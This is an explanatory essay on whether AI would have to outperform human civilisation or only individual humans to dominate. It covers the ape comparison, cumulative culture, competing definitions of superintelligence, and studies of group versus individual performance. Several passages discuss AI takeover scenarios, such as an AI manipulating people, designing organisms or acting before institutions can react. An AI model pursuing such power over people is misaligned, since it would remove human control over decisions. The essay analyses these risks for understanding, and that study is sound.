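# Whether advanced AI would have to surpass human civilisation or only individual humans

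## The comparison with apes and what it leaves out

The ape comparison is the argument that artificial intelligence (AI) will one day dominate humans as humans now dominate apes, because greater intelligence brings dominance. Gorillas are far stronger than people, yet their survival depends largely on what people decide. On this argument, if machines become more intelligent than people, people will depend on machines in the same way. That outcome would be AI dominance, a state in which AI systems, instead of humans, decide what happens in the world.

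The main objection to the comparison is that humans overtook apes with the help of languages, tools, knowledge and organisations built up over many generations. A lone human without any of these is not an especially powerful animal. An AI cleverer than any one person would still face everything that humanity has built up, though it might be able to use much of it, as no ape ever could. The dispute is therefore partly about whether AI would have to surpass individual humans or human civilisation as a whole.

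### The argument in its usual form

The worry that machines could take control is about as old as AI research. In a 1951 lecture in Manchester, the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". The computer scientist Stuart Russell quotes the lecture in *If We Succeed* (2022). He reasons that intelligence gives humans power over the world and other species, so when they build systems with superhuman intelligence, they will face the problem of keeping power forever over entities far more powerful than themselves. Shortform, a publisher of book summaries, traces the popular name "gorilla problem" to Russell's book *Human Compatible*.

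By power Russell means the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of what others want or do. With its unstated step written in, the ape comparison runs as follows:

1. Humans dominate apes because humans are more intelligent.
2. AI will be more intelligent than humans.
3. The intelligence in which AI will exceed humans is the same advantage that humans had over apes.
4. AI will therefore dominate humans, unless humans find a way to prevent it.

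The main problem is in step 3. "Intelligence" can mean one individual's mental ability or collective intelligence, which is what a group of people can work out or achieve together, including through its institutions, records and tools. Step 1 is most convincing when it refers to everything humans can do together, but people who assert step 2 often have in mind a machine that outthinks any single person. If "intelligence" changes meaning between the two steps, the conclusion does not follow.

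Russell partly guards against this by defining general-purpose AI as systems that can quickly learn to perform well wherever humans "or collections of humans" can, which is a higher standard than matching one person. Russell also rejects a single scale of intelligence. A search engine, for example, remembers very well but cannot plan, and the reverse is true of a chess program. Russell therefore expects no single moment when AI overtakes humans. Writers disagree about whether superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans across almost all tasks, must surpass a person, a large organisation or all of humanity.

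### Alice, Bob and the stock of culture

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, illustrates the objection with two imaginary people: Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, a person of average ability in the United States today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans, along with furniture, electronics and information. Bob also benefits from far better coordination through banks, instant messaging and the internet, whereas the most Alice might have is an occasional meeting of several tribes. Intelligence produced much of what Bob has, but it was almost entirely the intelligence of Alice and everyone who lived between them, rather than Bob's own.

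Grace also compares people within one society, saying that today's geniuses live much as average people do. This claim concerns living standards and leaves open how far exceptional ability helps someone gain power over others. The example of Alice and Bob is also limited because both have human brains, and no chimpanzee could take Bob's place. It therefore makes a good case that individual intelligence is not enough for great power, but it gives no reason to think intelligence is unnecessary.

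Bob has inherited cumulative culture, the knowledge, skills and tools that people pass on and improve over generations until no individual could have invented them alone. The psychologist Michael Tomasello and colleagues introduced the term in 1993 to explain why human and animal repertoires differ so much. *Cumulative Culture* (Derex, 2026) compares the process to a ratchet, a toothed wheel that turns only one way. Somebody makes a useful change, others copy it, and the improved version becomes the starting point for the next change. Learners need not understand why a technique works. If they tend to copy whoever is most successful, good techniques spread and bad ones die out. However, a population that becomes too small or isolated may lose skills.

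Joseph Henrich and Michael Muthukrishna, who study cultural evolution, use the term "collective brain" for a connected population whose members' ideas spread and recombine. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* (2022) says that an innovation no more requires a specific innovator than a thought requires a specific neuron. On this account, large advances come mostly from luck and from recombining existing ideas, and seldom from one person reasoning a problem through. Derex gives the smartphone and the standard model of particle physics as examples of things no one person could have produced.

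This inheritance also includes institutions, which are lasting arrangements of rules and roles that coordinate many people, such as states, markets, firms and science. Derex counts norms and institutions as social technologies, which people improve over generations much as they improve tools. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) describe political, legal and scientific institutions as ways of processing information that help groups make better decisions. For example, a court may require both sides to produce evidence before anyone rules on the case.

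### What apes and small children can do

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same tests to apes and very young children to see how far their minds differ before culture has had most of its effect. They wanted to compare two explanations for the difference. Human brains are roughly three times as large as those of other great apes, and the general intelligence hypothesis is that the extra size improves every kind of thinking. If so, children should lead apes by a similar margin on all tasks. The cultural intelligence hypothesis is that humans have an early talent for learning from others and communicating with them, and that most of their later abilities grow out of what they learn this way. If so, children who have not yet been to school should lead on social tasks and be roughly level with apes on the rest.

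The researchers tested 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries, 32 orangutans at a care centre in Indonesia and 105 German children aged two and a half. Each participant did 16 tasks, which took three to five hours over several days. The physical tasks included following a hidden reward as it moved, choosing the larger of two quantities and picking out a tool that would work. The social tasks involved copying a solution someone had just demonstrated, using another's pointing or gaze, or working out what a person was trying and failing to do. The average share of correct responses was as follows.

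| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical, overall** | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Space | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Quantities | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Causality | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| **Social, overall** | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Social learning | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Communication | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Understanding others' aims and gaze | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

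Children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks, but on the social tasks the children scored about twice as high as either ape species. The gap was by far the widest in learning from a demonstration. But when a reward lay out of reach, 74% of the chimpanzees used a stick to get it, compared with 23% of the children.

Herrmann and colleagues think the results strongly support the cultural hypothesis, but they have some reservations. Participants could succeed by guessing on most of the physical tasks but only a third of the social ones, so the scores can be used to compare species but not the two kinds of task. The children also did better than the apes on causal tasks that didn't involve handling tools, so the distinctive human ability might be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's intentions.

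Others doubt whether such comparisons are fair. *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* lists studies that compared apes with children and finds that the researchers tested the apes in cages and the children outside them, and that the groups also differed in age and preparation. Some of this applies here, since the children had a parent in the room and only apes sat behind mesh. In *The Gap is Social*, Tomasello and Moll (2010) answer the related complaint that a human tester favours human subjects. They say that earlier research had found no such effect on many of the tasks, and that the children were if anything the shyest participants. It is hard to say which way captivity biases the results. Kalan and Tennie (2026) point out in *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars* that captive apes may have suffered early trauma, such as losing their mothers to illegal trade, but that contact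 with humans can also improve their social learning.

Age matters more for the ape comparison. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, and toddlers already equalled them on physical problems, so humans may develop an advantage in individual ability later in childhood, with or without culture. Tomasello and Moll disagree, arguing that a child who grew up alone on a desert island would think much as apes do. Running that experiment would be unethical, and a test of two-year-olds cannot replace it. The scores support the narrower conclusion that much of the early difference lies in skills for learning from other people, which are themselves a feature of individual human minds.

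### Culture in other animals

Kalan and Tennie, who come from opposite sides of a long dispute between field and laboratory researchers, agree that apes have culture. The open question is how far that culture accumulates. Critics of the ape comparison often add that apes have no cumulative culture, but without qualification that claim is out of date.

One test is whether an animal can learn from others what it could not discover for itself. van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, gave a puzzle box to each of two chimpanzee groups at a Zambian sanctuary. To get food, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer and hold it open, put the ball in and push the drawer back. In three months none of the 66 chimpanzees did this. The researchers then trained one female in each group. Fourteen others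 learned the skill, each after watching at least nine successful attempts, although one chimpanzee watched more than 400 times and never learned it.

Bumblebees passed a similar test. *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (Bridges, Royka and colleagues, 2024) describes a box in which a bee had to push a blue tab aside, for no reward, before it could push a red tab and reach sugar solution. Bees without a teacher never opened it, even in a colony that had access for three hours a day over 24 days. Of 15 bees that foraged alongside a trained demonstrator, five learned to open it. In both experiments, though, people devised the solution and trained the first animal, and the others learned one finished skill. Neither group went on to improve that skill over generations, as cumulative culture requires.

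Evidence of accumulation in the wild is less direct. Cassandra Gunasekaram and colleagues compared genetic links between chimpanzee populations at 35 African sites with the foraging techniques at each. The University of Zurich's *"Genetic Time Machine" Reveals Complex Chimpanzee Cultures* (2024) reports that the most complex techniques, in which chimpanzees use several tools in sequence, had the strongest links across populations that now live far apart. This is what one would expect if chimpanzees rarely invented such toolsets and migrating females carried them between groups. Where simple and complex versions both occur, there is genetic evidence of past contact, so the complex versions probably developed from the simple ones. The researchers call this cumulative culture at an early stage.

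In *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative* (2024), Morgan and Feldman accept that other animals also accumulate culture. They propose that human culture differs in being open-ended, meaning that it can keep producing new things indefinitely. Leafcutter ants have handed down their fungus crops for millions of years, and whale songs grow more complex as they spread, but animal traditions eventually stop developing. In Arizona State University's *What makes human culture unique?* (2024), Morgan explains the difference using the example of making breakfast, which has subgoals that each contain further steps in a fixed order. Humans can build and remember such nested sequences almost without limit, and other animals perhaps cannot. Derex likewise notes that the animal cases typically lack a sustained rise in complexity, but warns that researchers have no agreed definition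 of cumulative culture.

Apes therefore have culture, and it may accumulate a little, but it is not open-ended as human culture is. Morgan and Feldman's proposal also makes it harder to treat culture and individual intelligence as rival explanations of human success. If open-ended culture depends on being able to hold long plans in mind, then a difference between individual minds helped produce the difference between ape and human culture.

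### Two different contests

The comparison with apes is inexact because humans had an open-ended, accumulating culture when they met apes, which had almost none. AI would meet humans who have such a culture, and it could use much of that culture itself.

| | Humans and apes | AI and humans |
|---|---|---|
| Side with greater individual intelligence | Humans | AI, by assumption |
| Culture behind that side | Its own, accumulated over many generations | At first, whatever it can draw from humanity's |
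| Culture behind the other side | Local traditions with little accumulation | Open-ended, including states, markets and sciences |
| What the first side could take over from the other | Very little | A great deal |

In his written debate with Yudkowsky about the dangers of AI, Richard Ngo observes that chimpanzees evolved without a cumulative culture around them, whereas developers train AI inside one from the start. Russell goes further and expects general-purpose AI to have all the knowledge and skills of the human race. Grace is more guarded. Some of what people inherit is tacit knowledge, which is held in practice, habits and equipment rather than written down. Much of the rest is useful only to those with access, meaning the rights, accounts, money, equipment and positions that let an agent use what society has built.

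This difference may make AI dominance harder than the ape comparison suggests, or easier, or it may not matter. Grace raises all three possibilities in one essay. She doubts that anything smaller than a society could match a society's achievements, but guesses that AI may still be better placed to compete than a comparison of individual minds implies. She also allows that the mistake about human success may change little.

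## What surpassing humanity would mean

An AI could do almost everything better than any single person and still be less capable than a large company or a scientific field. Writers set very different thresholds for superintelligence, so two people can disagree about when it will arrive even if they expect AI to develop in the same way.

### Six yardsticks

Advanced AI can be compared with a median person, the best expert, a team, a large organisation, a whole research field, or all of humanity with its tools. Designing an airliner shows how much their abilities differ. The median person could not begin. The best aircraft engineer might sketch a workable outline, and a good team could design a wing. A manufacturer with tens of thousands of employees can design the whole aircraft, but it relies on the field of aeronautics for methods that no single company developed, and on the rest of humanity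 for alloys, fuel and airports.

The result also depends on the tasks, the time allowed and the equipment. For example, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) argue in *Position* that a human driver without modern safety aids would be a poor comparison for testing whether a self-driving car is safe enough, because real drivers have those aids. They leave open whether people should generally have AI tools in such tests.

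### What the main definitions require

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in practically every field, including science, general wisdom and social skills. The comparison is with the best individual expert.

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* still compares AI with humans across nearly all domains, but it distinguishes three forms, which *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, summarises. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, only much faster. A quality superintelligence can do mental work that humans in practice cannot. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, and its performance across many general domains must vastly exceed that of "any current cognitive system", a phrase the EA Forum's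 *Collective superintelligence* takes from the book. It therefore has to outperform existing organisations as well as individuals. Bostrom ties the threshold to the early twenty-first century because humanity's collective intelligence has grown so much that by Stone Age standards it might already look close to superintelligent.

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out levels of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as a person at most tasks. They rank a system against adults who have the relevant skill, so they compare its written English only with that of fluent writers. A "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile on most mental tasks, an "expert" one the 90th and an "exceptional" one the 99th. The top level, artificial superintelligence (ASI), outperforms "100% of humans", meaning each person individually rather than humanity as a whole.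 AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, counts as superhuman at that one task because it does better than the world's top scientists. A general system that only just beat the best person at most tasks would qualify as ASI.

Other definitions use groups. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) requires a superintelligence to beat panels of human experts in every family of tasks tested, under the same conditions. The margin in each family is

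*m* = *d* / (*s* / √*n*),

where *d* is the AI's average lead, *s* is how much the lead varies from task to task (its standard deviation) and *n* is the number of tasks. A margin of 2 might count as a win. If the AI leads by one point on average and the standard deviation is ten points, then *m* is 1 with 100 tasks and 2 with 400. A reliable lead is therefore enough on this test, even if it is small, although the scale has further conditions such as accelerating self-improvement. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) is more demanding and describes superintelligence as capable of intellectual feats that no human "or even collection of humans" can perform. Read literally, that includes all of humanity.

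*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects human performance as the reference point and proposes measuring how quickly a system learns important new tasks. This may be a better way to track AI progress, but it cannot replace a comparison with humans when the question is whether AI would overpower them.

### The Google DeepMind bar

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sets the most explicit bar of this kind. It uses "AGI" for a system at roughly the level of a median person on most mental tasks, while ASI must exceed large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. A group's performance means the best that well-coordinated people from anywhere in the world could achieve, whether through one brilliant member or a team of the ideal size. Shane Legg and Allan Dafoe worked on both this paper and the earlier levels of AGI.

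To make this concrete, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, using the technology and knowledge available in 2010. Such a group is about the size of a big corporation or an entire specialised research field. ASI must reliably outperform groups like this in a tenth of the time or less. A system that equalled human experts across a broad range of tasks would fall between AGI and ASI.

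Genewein and colleagues fix the date because people can do more with better textbooks, education and machines, so an AI that surpassed the humans of one decade might not surpass those of the next. In the extreme case, humans could match ASI at any task by building an ASI and giving it the task. The paper rules this out by limiting the experts to ten years and the technology of 2010. The limit seems to work, since a whole research field worked on AI from 2010 to 2020 and came nowhere near superintelligence.

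Because the date is fixed, however, an AI could pass the test without surpassing people today, who have better tools, including AI. The 20,000 experts are also only one in 400,000 of the world's eight billion people.

The paper also considers a "human obsolescence" definition, under which a system is ASI if it performs virtually as well alone as it does with a large group of humans. Genewein and colleagues set this definition aside because the bar could be much higher, since people might use AI to extend their own abilities far into the superhuman range and so keep contributing. They also consider the name misleading, because even if people could add no useful thinking, they would still be needed to direct the system towards results that humans find worthwhile.

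The second reason assumes that humans remain in charge, which would no longer be true if AI became dominant. The rejected definition has some use when considering AI dominance, because an AI that gains nothing from human thought depends less on human cooperation. Such an AI might still need people to run power stations and repair machines.

### How many copies would match the experts

Suppose the group has 20,000 experts. Over ten years, they do 200,000 expert-years of work. An AI copy that is as capable as one expert but works ten times faster does ten expert-years of work each year. If coordination took no extra work, 20,000 copies could do the same work in one year.

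No copy in this example is cleverer than a human expert. But Genewein and colleagues say a single ASI may consist of millions of instances working in parallel, so an AI could approach the standard of a research field through speed and numbers alone. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, has estimated that a developer could run hundreds of millions of copies, far more than the twenty thousand here. However, the copies would only equal the experts, and ASI has to outperform them. Each copy would also have to match a specialist in whatever part of the problem it took on.

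Both the humans and the AI copies lose some effort to coordination, because members of any large group spend time on meetings, repeat each other's work and misunderstand instructions. If *h* is the share of the humans' effort that remains useful and *a* is the same share for the AI, the number of copies needed is 20,000 × *h* / *a*. The shares below are illustrative.

| Useful share of human effort | Useful share of AI effort | Copies needed for one year |
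|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 20,000 |
| 100% | 50% | 40,000 |
| 50% | 50% | 20,000 |
| 50% | 80% | 12,500 |

Coordination losses put the AI at a disadvantage only if it coordinates worse than people do. Genewein and colleagues give reasons to expect it to coordinate better. Copies of an AI can exchange information far faster than people can, and an AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee, which would reduce the need for layers of management. But human groups benefit from having members who know different things, and it is an open research question whether near-identical copies can gain as much from working together.

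Coordination losses may also grow with the size of the group. If each doubling of the number of copies raised useful output by 80% instead of 100%, it would take about 118,000 copies to do the work of 20,000 perfectly coordinated experts. If output stopped rising at some group size, adding copies beyond that size would not help.

Speed and numbers are not interchangeable either. At human speed, 200,000 copies would also supply 200,000 expert-years in one year, but none of them could spend ten years developing an idea. *Superintelligence 5* says that a person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once would be only a little quicker than one. Thinking faster helps less when work depends on the physical world. If two of the experts' ten years were spent waiting for experiments that nobody could shorten, an AI thinking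 ten times faster would need 0.8 years for the rest and 2.8 years in total. It would miss the one-year deadline however many copies it had, unless it found a method that needed less waiting.

### Performance and power

These definitions mainly concern performance, meaning how well a system can solve a set problem under stated conditions. They do not directly measure power, the ability to get one's way whatever others want. Morris and colleagues rate systems by what they could do, even if nobody has deployed them, because legal or social obstacles may keep a capable system out of use. They treat autonomy separately, since people can choose to use a very capable AI as a tool they fully control. A system could therefore reach the top level without making any real-world decisions. Genewein and colleagues also stress that physics and the limits of computation would keep ASI from being all-knowing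 or all-powerful.

Surpassing a group is also different from gaining power over it. The chess champion Garry Kasparov once won a game against the rest of the world, whose players chose their moves together over the internet. He surpassed the group at chess but gained no power over its members. A burglar who knows less about security than a bank's staff can still rob the bank if somebody has left a door unlocked. An AI trying to take control would need access and would have to deal with people who resisted, but it would not necessarily have to outperform them at everything.

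Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article on a website about AI risk, gives reasons to think that an AI that performed well enough would gain power. A strongly superhuman AI might design its own organisms, or manipulate people so well that it overcame an initial lack of resources. It might also act before any human organisation could react. These are predictions about how far intelligence can make up for a lack of access, and an AI could meet any of the definitions above without proving them right.

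### Better than any person but no large firm

An AI that outperforms every individual on almost all mental tasks, but does not outperform any large firm overall, divides the definitions.

| Definition | Yardstick | Would this AI be superintelligent? |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 1998 | Best expert | Yes, if its lead is large |
| Morris and colleagues | Best person at each task | Yes |
| *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* | Panel of experts | Only if it beats the panels and meets the other conditions |
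| Genewein and colleagues | Large organisation or research field | No |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Any collection of humans | No |

However, few firms would be ahead of such an AI at everything. Arbital distinguishes tasks that many people can divide among themselves from tasks they cannot. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But if a company the size of Microsoft had competed at the board game Go in 2010, it could have done little better than choose its strongest player. An AI that beat every individual at Go would have beaten the company too. The AI in this example would therefore trail the firm mainly on work that people can divide.

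This matters for AI dominance because, according to Arbital, business strategy is more like Go than aircraft design, and firms often plan worse than their cleverest employee. If so, the AI could plan better than a firm while being unable to build what the firm builds. The firm would still have its money, factories and legal rights.

The situation might not last, either. If the developer could afford thousands of copies, the copies could divide the work as a firm's employees do, and the AI might soon catch up. The firm could also start using the AI itself. An AI would stay between the two levels only while copies were scarce or worked together badly.

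### Institutions as existing superintelligences

Some writers argue that humans have long lived with superintelligences. The Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* reports a November 2025 talk by Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, who said that corporations, democracies, religions and cultures have capabilities that individual humans lack. His example was Kaizen, a Japanese approach to manufacturing in which factory workers learn selected facts about the wider production process. No worker can know everything that goes into a car, but each can improve one step with the right information. Weyl also stressed common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something and knows that everyone else knows it. This lets large groups act together. He considers the ability to monitor oneself and respond to new information more important to intelligence than completing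 a task as a human would.

Kuipers (2012) described corporations as artificial creatures that already take part in society as intelligent agents. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) question what "human scale" means, since human intelligence is already collective. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounting system did for the economy. In their view, the system was more intelligent than the scribe.

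Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence excludes companies and the scientific community. Bostrom accepts that they can do things no individual can, but says they are not intellects and perform much worse than one person in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

That example is fairly weak, because an organisation can appoint a spokesperson. If a group gets credit for its best member's work, as Genewein and colleagues propose, it can always do at least as well as that member. The 2014 threshold for collective superintelligence excludes present-day institutions by definition, since none can vastly outperform every present-day system.

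Speed and quality of thought are better reasons to reserve the word. AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk, points out that no number of people could write an operating system in one minute. It also says that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity, where Einstein succeeded. Nobody has tested that guess, and Genewein and colleagues note that Einstein could not have developed the theory if he had had to farm or hunt for food. Still, a group whose members all lack an idea cannot get it by dividing up the work. Institutions also make mistakes that outsiders can see. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* observes that share prices often rise as soon as companies dismiss chief executives whom investors already considered a mistake.

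Weyl is right that institutions exceed individuals at many important tasks, but they do not meet Bostrom's requirement of doing so in nearly every field. It would also be unsafe to infer that AI will be as manageable as companies have been. Companies consist of people, who can refuse orders or go to prison, and they face governments and rivals whose people think just as fast. An AI may have none of these limits.

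## What human groups can do that individuals cannot

How far a group can outdo its best member depends largely on how the task combines the members' work. A thousand people can dig a canal that nobody could dig alone in a lifetime, but a thousand weak chess players may choose no better move than one of them would. An AI that overtook the best person would therefore also overtake all of humanity on some tasks, but still be far behind humanity as a whole on others.

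### Three kinds of task

On an additive task, a group's output is the sum of its members' contributions. BCcampus' *Chapter 10. Working Groups*, part of a psychology textbook, gives tug of war as an example. In practice, ten people pull less than ten times as hard as one because some effort is wasted. In work published in 1913, the French engineer Max Ringelmann found that larger groups of men pulled harder on ropes in total but less hard per man. Much office work is also additive. A large accounting firm can prepare far more tax returns than one accountant, though each return may be no better.

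Psychologists call a task disjunctive when the group does as well as its best member. If one person in a quiz team knows the answer and the others accept it, the team gets the point. Adding people helps only by making it more likely that someone knows the answer.

People divide a specialist task into parts that need different skills and then fit the parts together, as a surgical team does. Suppose a project needs 20 specialities and each takes five years to learn. One person would need 100 years of training, whereas 20 people could be ready in five. But one bad part can spoil the whole. If a machine has 1,000 essential parts and each independently has a 99.9% chance of working, they will all work only 37% of the time. Organisations therefore have to put a lot of effort into checking.

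Most real work mixes these kinds, and the mixture can differ even between similar activities. The textbook cites a 1974 study in which individual players' skill accounted for 99% of team performance in baseball but only 35% in basketball.

### The best of a million people

To surpass humanity, an AI needs a smaller lead over individuals on best-member tasks than on other kinds of task. Suppose an ability follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. The standard deviation measures the spread, and about two-thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the mean. Only one person in a million is more than 4.75 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million people would on average be slightly higher, at about 4.9. The last column below converts these figures to an IQ-like scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15.

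| People in the group | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Same score on the IQ-like scale |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 123 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 138 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 158 |
| 1 million | 4.9 | 173 |
| 8 billion | 6.4 | 196 |

Going from 100 people to a million multiplies the group by 10,000 but less than doubles its best member's lead over the average. An AI five standard deviations above the average would be ahead of everyone in about three out of four groups of a million. At seven standard deviations, only one person in about 780 billion would match it, and far fewer people than that have ever lived.

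Grace makes the same point about mathematics in a footnote to her essay. If several people can solve problems of difficulty 9 but nobody can solve one of difficulty 10, then society as a whole cannot solve one of difficulty 10 either. The first AI to do so would be only mildly better than the best human mathematician, yet it would have surpassed all of humanity at solving hard problems. On tasks like this, it hardly matters whether AI is compared with the best person or with civilisation.

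The calculation depends on several assumptions. Some abilities may have more extreme high performers than a bell curve predicts, in which case large populations gain more from their size. But people who had the same teachers tend to miss the same ideas, so a million of them may offer much less variety than a million independent attempts.

A group also has to recognise the best answer when somebody proposes it. The textbook describes a puzzle in which a man buys a horse for $50, sells it for $60, buys it back for $70 and sells it again for $80. He makes $20, but this is not obvious to everyone. In one study, when somebody in a group suggested the right answer, only 80% of groups chose it. A group may therefore do worse than its best member even on a task that should suit groups.

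People can sometimes divide hard problems into easier ones, too. Mathematicians rely on theorems that other people have proved, and a problem of difficulty 10 might break down into thirty problems of difficulty 9. If no one person had time for all thirty, a community could solve a problem that its best member could not, and an AI would have to beat the community. Grace's example works only for problems that nobody can divide in this way.

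### Experiments with small groups

AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* lists seven experiments, published between 1924 and 2015, that compared groups with individuals. Groups mostly did better, though not always in the same way. In Gordon's 1924 study of estimating weights, the average of many people's guesses was more accurate than individual guesses, because random errors tend to cancel out. In Shaw's 1932 study of reasoning problems, groups of four succeeded much more often than individuals. Shaw's results also suggest that groups can be good at catching mistakes. On the two problems that nobody solved, most of the suggestions that groups rejected were wrong, and usually someone other than the proposer had rejected them.

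More people did not always help. Taylor and Faust found in 1952 that groups beat individuals at a game like twenty questions, but groups of four did no better than pairs. In Thorndike's 1938 study, groups were better than individuals at solving crosswords but not at making them.

Beating a typical individual is a fairly low bar. In *Task complexity moderates group synergy*, Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2021) asked when a group can beat its strongest member. Participants assigned students to rooms. Each student valued each room differently, and some students could not share a room or live next door to each other. Participants tried to maximise the total value without breaking these rules. The researchers could make the task more complex by adding students, rooms and rules, without changing the kind of task it was.

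The researchers first tested 1,200 people recruited online, each working alone. In a second round, 591 people worked in 197 groups of three while another 237 worked alone. Everyone did five problems, ranging from very simple to very complex, with up to ten minutes for each. Group members could send each other text messages and move different students at the same time. The researchers then compared the groups with sets of people who had worked separately.

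On complex problems, but not simple ones, groups were as fast as the fastest individual and more efficient than the most efficient one, with efficiency measured as score divided by time taken. But groups did not find better solutions than the best individual. The business school magazine Knowledge at Wharton quotes one of the researchers, Duncan Watts, as saying that teams did "almost as well as the very best individual" on complex tasks, only much faster. They tried more solutions and explored a wider range of possibilities. According to *Can we predict whether a team of interacting individuals will outperform*, from the Computational Social Science Lab at Penn, the gain in speed outweighed a loss in the quality of solutions.

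The groups' advantage was therefore speed, and it required more labour. If three people finish in the same time as the fastest individual, they have spent three times as many working hours. The result still matters for a contest in which the faster side wins. It doesn't show that a group can find an answer that its best member couldn't, and because everyone had the same job, it is evidence about teamwork more than specialisation.

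Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2023) analysed the same groups further in *The Effects of Group Composition and Dynamics on Collective Performance* to find out what made some better than others. They found that the members' average skill mattered more than all the other factors combined, including how varied their skills were and how well they read other people's emotions. More conversation took more time than any improvement in the solution was worth, although groups whose members took turns were considerably faster.

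This seems to conflict with a well-known 2010 study by Woolley and colleagues, also on AI Impacts' list, in which a group's ability to coordinate mattered more than its members' intelligence. Part of the difference may be that Almaatouq and colleagues measured skill at the same task the groups then performed, and a general intelligence test would predict success at that task less well.

Groups can sometimes beat their best member on quality as well. *When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together* (Meslec, Curşeu and colleagues, 2014) compared different ways of getting groups to make decisions. Groups did best when members were encouraged to identify the best person among them and build on that person's work.

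### Learning from the best over generations

A population can do the same thing repeatedly, which is how culture builds on earlier gains. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) uses a mathematical model of this process to explain why the people of Tasmania had unusually simple tools.

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from the rest of Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more, including fishing nets, boomerangs and barbed spears. Earlier Tasmanians had made bone tools, but these became rarer over thousands of years and disappeared about 3,500 years ago.

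In the model, every learner tries to copy the most skilled person in the population. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few are better, through luck or experiment. The average level of skill then changes by

*Δz* = −*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*),

where:

- *Δz* is the change in average skill after one round of learning, which may be a season or a generation;
- *α* is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, and is larger for skills that are harder to learn;
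- *β* is how much the copies differ from one another;
- *N* is the number of people who learn from each other, and ln *N* is its natural logarithm;
- 0.577 is a mathematical constant that arises because, in the distribution Henrich chose, the average copy is somewhat better than the most common one.

The term *β* ln *N*, another best-of-*N* calculation, gives the average gap between the most skilled of *N* people and the rest. Learners in a larger population therefore have a more skilled person to copy. Variation also helps, because learners who make different mistakes will occasionally make a useful one.

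Skill stays constant when the losses from bad copying equal the gains from copying the best. Setting *Δz* to zero gives the critical population size,

*N\** = *e*^(*α*/*β* − 0.577),

where *e* is about 2.718. If *α* is eight times *β*, the critical size is *e*^7.423, or about 1,670 learners. A smaller population will gradually lose the skill, and a larger one will improve it. Henrich estimates very roughly that Tasmania had 800 learners for any given skill, since there were about 4,000 people, men and women did different work, and children and older people would seldom take up new practices. The table compares a population of that size with one of 4,000 learners.

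| *α*/*β* | Critical number of learners | Change per round with 800 learners | Change per round with 4,000 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 620 | +0.26*β* | +1.87*β* |
| 8 | 1,670 | −0.74*β* | +0.87*β* |
| 9 | 4,550 | −1.74*β* | −0.13*β* |

If the number of learners fell from 4,000 to 800, the easiest of these skills would keep improving, but more slowly, while the one of middle difficulty would begin to decay. Henrich sees this pattern in Tasmania, where stone tools became somewhat finer as bone tools disappeared.

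A one-off comparison between an AI and the best living person also leaves out the population's improvement over time. In the model, with 4,000 learners and a ratio of 8, the best person is 8.3*β* above the average, and the average rises by 0.87*β* per round. After ten rounds, the average person would be more skilled than the best person was at the start. An AI slightly ahead of today's best human would have to keep improving to stay ahead, although it would have plenty of time if each round took a generation.

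### The dispute over Tasmania

Laboratory experiments support the mechanism. In *Experimental evidence for the influence of group size on cultural complexity* (2013), Maxime Derex and colleagues had groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 people play a computer game in which they could make a simple arrowhead or a complicated fishing net and learn from one another's attempts. Larger groups lost less of what they knew, made improvements more often, and were more likely to keep both skills. However, the game was short and involved at most 16 people, so it cannot show what happened to several thousand people over 10,000 years.

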